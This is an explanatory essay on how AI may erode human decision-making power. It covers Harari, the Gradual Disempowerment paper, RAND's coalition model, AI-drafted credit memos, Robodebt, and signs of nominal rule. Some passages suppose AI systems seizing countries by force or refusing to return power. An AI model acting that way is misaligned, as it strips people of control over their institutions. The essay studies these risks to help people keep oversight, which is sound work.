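Harari has changed his account of who gains power. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, Harari (2018) argued that people would willingly hand over more and more choices, including whom to date or marry, as they learned to trust algorithms more than their own feelings. But he expected AI to obey its human masters and strengthen a small elite. On that view, voters become figureheads, because free elections may survive as a "facade" while the people who control the AI grow more powerful.

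By 2024 he was warning the elite too. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Gardels, he called AI an agent rather than a tool and said dictators should fear it. He pointed out that powerful subordinates overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, while no democratic revolution ever toppled one.

Yuval Noah Harari's recent warnings concentrate on finance. In an interview in Hindustan Times' *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI*, he said that in ten years humans will probably understand the financial system as little as cows and chickens do now. In October 2026 he said ten or twenty years, according to Business Today's *'There won't be money anymore'*. La Nación's *Yuval Noah Harari, sobre los peligros económicos y políticos de la IA*, a fuller account of the first interview, adds that if a crash had causes beyond human understanding,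 human decision-makers couldn't work out a political response. Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial* reports that he doesn't think any of this is inevitable.

In one of Harari's examples, reported in HotNews.ro's *Yuval Noah Harari*, a bank customer is refused a loan and can't find anyone able to explain the algorithm's decision. This does happen, but the obstacle has often been secrecy rather than complexity. SCHUFA and SafeRent both kept their weights secret, whereas Coots and colleagues could rebuild a lender's model once they had its data. A court can order a company to explain a secret formula, but that wouldn't help if no human could understand the explanation. In consumer credit, there is much better evidence of secrecy than of algorithms too complex for humans to understand.

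### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument more fully, concluding that humanity could permanently lose control of its economy, culture and governments even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Citizens and customers visibly steer governments and companies by voting and shopping. But governments also need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, which has given them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders, and those officers can refuse. Companies need workers and customers, and in the US about 60% of national income pays for labour.

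Suppose a government raises $80 billion a year from taxes on workers and $20 billion from taxes on AI companies. If a tenth of the workers stopped working for a year in protest, the government would lose about $8 billion. If the two amounts were reversed, it would lose about $2 billion, a quarter as much. A government with automated police would also have less to fear from protesters in the streets.

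The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, a country that lives largely on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues note that such governments depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. However, Norway was a democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. Most pensioners no longer work or serve in the army, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote. These examples suggest that established institutions can protect people whose labour a government doesn't need. But Norway still depends on Norwegians to staff its army and ministries, so its example doesn't show what would happen if machines did those jobs too.

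In the milder future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people may be rich and governments efficient. Politicians still formally decide, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. In the harsher future, people cannot secure basic necessities.

The researchers doubt that one institution could rescue another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The researchers propose limits on AI's authority, but expect companies and countries to get around limits that cost them money. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

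This is an argument about incentives, and the paper doesn't measure whether the process has begun. It also describes both citizens and leaders losing power, which may not happen together. A president with an obedient robot army would need her citizens less, but she would hold a great deal of power herself.

### Which steps hold for loans, homes and dates

The case for software is strong where it makes the same kind of prediction many times. At the large US auto lender, loans underwritten by software earned about 10% more than those underwritten by people. The case is weak for dating, where researchers could not use questionnaires to predict which two people would particularly suit each other. It is weaker still for the decisions that reach a prime minister. A lender with 10,000 new loans a month soon has thousands of outcomes to learn from, but a country might have one banking crisis in 20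 years. A prime minister therefore has almost no record to check when judging an algorithm meant to predict the next one.

Competition pushes companies towards automation, but the pressure depends on how much human oversight costs them. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people a day and approves another 1,000, earning an average of $250 on each loan. If reviewers cost $40 an hour, spending 4.8 minutes on each refusal costs $3,200 a day, or 1.3% of the profit. Spending half an hour on each costs $20,000, or 8%. A rival with no reviewers puts little pressure on the lender to drop the quick review, but quite a lot to avoid the careful one. So competition may lead companies to keep reviewers but give them too little time to be useful.

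Competition can also bring people back. It was one reason why the Chinese business lender restored its loan officers.

The best-supported step is filtering, as when a dating app chooses which profiles to show, or when Mikhail Arroyo's leasing agent saw only "Record(s) Found." But executives at the agent's own company had chosen that filter, so it took influence away from the agent and left it with people higher up.

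There is little evidence on fading skills in any of the three fields, so the best comparison comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the centres adopted AI and in 22% afterwards. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI, but the study wasn't randomised, and changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

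A bank could lose skills without any employee getting worse at the job. If software handles all the simple loans, the bank has no reason to hire junior underwriters, and in 15 years it may have no senior ones. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may stop learning a skill as soon as they expect machines to take it over.

Refusing an algorithm's advice already brings extra burdens. A mortgage lender takes on more liability if it approves someone against the automated finding, and RealPage allegedly required users to give reasons for rejecting a rent. However, people created these burdens through contracts and product design, and they can change them. Mortgage lenders also still refuse many people whom the software would approve.

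The last step is that outcomes stop depending on the person with the title. This fairly describes Arroyo's leasing agent, and probably many people who review loan refusals in a few minutes each, but not the executives who choose the cut-offs and filters.

### The credit committee

A bank's corporate credit committee has more power than a loan officer and less than a prime minister. Its members are senior bankers who approve large loans to companies and have the authority and expertise to refuse them. The Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026), a legal commentary, describes how AI can come to do much of the committee's work before it meets.

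In its scenario, a bank buys a tool for "financial spreading", which means copying a borrower's accounts into a standard format. The tool starts to flag borrowers that are close to breaking their loan terms, then to draft parts of the memo that the committee reads. Managers come to rely on its warnings, and the bank's risk ratings begin to follow the tool's output. No one has decided to let AI into the credit decision, so no one has updated the credit policy or tested the tool for its new role.

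Suppose a manufacturer with $20 million of debt reports yearly earnings of $4 million. It says that $1.5 million of its costs were one-off and asks the bank to add them back, which would raise earnings to $5.5 million. The bank allows debt of up to four times earnings, so the company passes with the adjustment, at 3.6 times, but fails without it, at 5 times. If the company has reported the same "one-off" costs three years in a row, the committee should probably reject the adjustment. But if the software accepts it and the memo gives only the 3.6, the members may spend the meeting discussing the interest rate, unaware that the company passed only because of the adjustment.

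The members still have a real vote, since replacing them with someone who always agreed with the memo would change the decision whenever they would have refused. But their vote matters much less if the memo leaves out a fact that would have changed their minds.

Junior analysts have always filtered what committees see, and some of them would have accepted the adjustment too. A committee member can ask an analyst why she accepted it and tell from her answer whether she thought about it. Two analysts may also make different mistakes, while the tool could accept the same dubious adjustment in every file. But once the bank notices the problem, it can correct the tool and recalculate every loan. Correcting a hundred analysts' habits and redoing their work would be much harder.

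The bank regulators' guidance on models may not address the problem. SR 26-2 covers the statistical model that rates the borrower but excludes the generative AI that drafts the memo, even though a single vendor's product may do both. The Legal 500 suggests asking who in the bank is responsible for the tool, whether people can override it, and whether the bank counts the overrides. The article gives no figures on how many committees work this way, so its scenario shows how the drift could happen, not how common it is.

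### Counting who can decide

The credit committee also helps explain the model in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from RAND, a US research organisation. The model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision. It represents a decision by its decisive coalitions, the groups that can settle it if their members agree. A coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end that power. The model assumes that AI systems can be members.

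A committee of five that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, since any three members form one. Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways AI can erode human power, and each would change this committee differently.

- **Human disenfranchisement.** The bank removes two members because software now does their work. Any two of the remaining three can decide, so the number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three.
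- **AI enfranchisement.** The bank gives two of the five seats to AI agents. There are still ten minimal coalitions, but only one consists entirely of humans.
- **AI agenda control.** All five members are human, but a loan reaches them only if the software rates it highly enough. Approval now requires the software and three members. The software can block a loan without any of them.

An organisation chart would show the first two changes but not the third, agenda control. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three because people don't know about the options they never see. Users of the dating app likewise don't know about the profiles it never shows them.

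Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the number and distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and who belongs to them. They also find that the erosion has a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. If a bank did whatever its software recommended, that coalition would consist of the software alone.

The number of minimal coalitions can mislead unless we also know who belongs to them. A jury that must be unanimous to convict or acquit also has only one minimal coalition, all twelve jurors, and each of them is powerful. Membership is hard to establish when software only advises. If the committee follows the software's memo 99% of the time, whether the software counts as a member depends on why the two agree, which can't be determined from the committee's voting rules.

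The end state is a mathematical result, so it doesn't show whether any real committee is approaching it. Boudreaux gives practical reasons why the loss might be permanent: AI systems in control might not give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing software from thousands of connected procedures would be expensive. He and his colleagues are now developing "agency audits" to assess how a new AI model might affect human decisions.

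### What leaders do with AI advice

There is little good evidence on how much executives and officials rely on AI. Surveys by companies that sell AI are a poor guide, because these companies benefit if bosses believe their rivals already depend on it. An executive who says she uses AI for decisions may mean anything from summarising a report to choosing which factory to close.

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders ran one of the few experiments and described it in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025. More than 300 managers and executives looked at the recent share price of Nvidia, the chip company, and predicted what it would be a month later. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues, while others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone could revise their answer. The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and they made worse forecasts than those who had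 talked to colleagues.

The accuracy result is weaker than it sounds because everyone was forecasting the same share price, so one bad month for Nvidia could make the optimists' forecasts inaccurate. The change in confidence is more informative because it shows that AI advice can influence experienced managers on a question nobody can answer reliably. But this was a training exercise with no money at stake.

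Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked AI services for a second opinion, and critics objected. A second opinion might make a leader more independent of his advisers. We would need to know what Kristersson thought before he asked, and how often he then changed his mind, to tell whether he depended on the AI. Boudreaux told RAND that he writes down his own ideas before consulting a model because he worries he will otherwise tend to accept whatever it gives him.

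### How kings lost their power

Constitutional monarchies show that a title can last for centuries after the power that went with it is gone. The British monarch must still approve every bill Parliament passes before it becomes law, but no monarch has refused since 1708. If someone who always agreed had held that power instead, the same bills would have become law.

The main problem with the analogy is that kings lost their power through force or the fear of it, not because advice became convenient. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, and Parliament's supporters had him executed in 1649. James II fled in 1688 after William of Orange invaded and some of his own officers deserted. Later monarchs gave up power more peacefully, but they knew what had happened to Charles I and, after 1793, to Louis XVI of France. The closest parallel would therefore be AI systems taking over some countries by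 force and the rest giving in, which is a different danger from a committee that slowly stops questioning its memos.

Unlike a credit model, the people who gained power when leaders became figureheads also had their own demands and could fight for them.

The analogy partly holds. English kings needed Parliament's consent to raise most taxes, so members could bargain with them, which fits Kulveit and colleagues' point about dependence. The royal veto also seems to have lapsed through disuse. After a few decades without one, a new veto would have caused a crisis. A board that has accepted every AI recommendation for ten years could find it similarly awkward to reject one.

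The comparison also shows that the rest of a country can benefit when its ruler becomes a figurehead. British voters can remove a government but not a king. When a leader loses influence, whether customers or citizens gain depends on who takes over that influence and whether anyone can remove the new holder.

### Can leaders take control back?

The strongest objection to the figurehead argument is that leaders set the software's goals and can withdraw its authority. The Chinese lender withdrew that authority when it gave its officers the final say again.

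The power to switch off the software is useful only if the organisation has another workable way to make decisions. Suppose a bank receives 2,000 loan applications a day and has kept ten officers, who need half an hour for each. They can handle 160 a day, so without the software, one day's applications would take them twelve and a half days. The directors would have the authority to stop using it but couldn't do so in practice without closing most of the business. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which would mean keeping some of the expertise that software makes unnecessary.

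Software is also easier to audit than staff. A bank can run 100,000 old applications through a changed model and see every decision that would differ. It can't ask a hundred loan officers to do that, and an officer shown the same file twice under different names might remember it. Such testing could give directors more control than they had when lending depended on the private judgment of hundreds of employees. But the bank needs access to the model, which a vendor may refuse, and someone has to run the tests, which Earnest allegedly failed to do.

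A third objection is that power may pass to the people who own or configure the software. SafeRent and Match Group have this power as owners, and WinnResidential's executives had it because they chose CrimSAFE's settings. Mint's *Harari's warning*, which comments on Harari's warning about finance, also asks whose interests such systems would serve.

The evidence from loans, homes and dating fits a shift of influence between people better than it fits rule by machines. Mostly front-line staff and customers lose influence, while executives and vendors gain it. Executives could lose control if companies also let AI choose the goals and the cut-offs, and a vendor could lose control if its managers no longer understood their own product.

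### Robodebt

Leaders sometimes have a reason to understate their control. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how automation can protect the people in charge from blame.

The government wanted to recover welfare overpayments. Payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only yearly totals. The scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

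A woman might be unemployed for half the year and correctly claim benefits, then find a job and earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in total. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. The government concludes that she hid A$13,000 of income while on benefits and demands money back. To prove it wrong, she has to find payslips that may be several years old.

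The government unlawfully claimed over A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. The method didn't use AI, and anyone could have checked it with a calculator. The software made the process faster by sending out claims without the checks that staff had previously made.

Ministers were more than figureheads in the automated debt scheme, because they approved it to save money after officials proposed the averaging method. Government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that the method didn't fit the law, and a royal commission found in 2023 that Cabinet had been misled about this. The commission criticised Scott Morrison, who was the responsible minister when Cabinet approved the scheme and later became prime minister, for failing to make proper enquiries. He rejected its findings about him.

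A minister who had asked to see the legal advice could have stopped the scheme before it started, so the choice of minister mattered. The government also abandoned averaging in November 2019, when it was about to lose a court case. A leader who had lost control would have tried and failed to stop the system, or would have been unable to find out what it was doing.

As the figurehead argument predicts, important information did not reach Cabinet, but this was because people withheld it. The case also reverses the moral crumple zone, in which a human takes the blame for what a machine did, since "the system" could be blamed for decisions that people had made.

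### Signs of nominal rule

RAND suggests watching how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. Kulveit and colleagues would also track the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and the complexity of laws as a rough measure of whether people can still understand them. A falling override rate is as ambiguous here as it is for a loan officer. These signs would be more informative for a board, a credit committee or a minister:

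| What to check | Useful delegation | Nominal rule |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Leaders can say what the system maximises and have changed it when it caused harm | They use the vendor's settings and can't say what they are |
| Missing options | They regularly see a sample of what the software left out | They see only its shortlist |
| Independent advice | People outside the software team can bring them contrary evidence | All their information comes through the same system |
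| Disagreement | Rejecting advice leads to an investigation of who was right | Rejecting advice needs special permission, while accepting it needs no reason |
| Switching off | Staff have practised working without the system | Nobody knows whether they could |
| Blame | The people who set the goals and staffing answer for failures | Leaders blame the system or the last person who signed |

A bank could test its credit committee directly. Suppose the committee considers 200 loans a year. The bank picks 40 of them at random and asks a second panel of equally senior people to decide on those as well. For 20 of these, the panel reads the same AI-drafted memo as the committee. For the other 20, it reads a memo that analysts wrote without AI.

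If the two panels disagree on 2 of the 20 loans when they read the same memo but on 8 when they read different ones, the memo is probably determining some of the decisions. To find out which memo was better, the bank would also have to compare the facts each one left out and, later, the repayments on the loans it made. It could repeat the test every year to see whether the committee was relying more on the AI and whether its analysts could still write a good memo without it.
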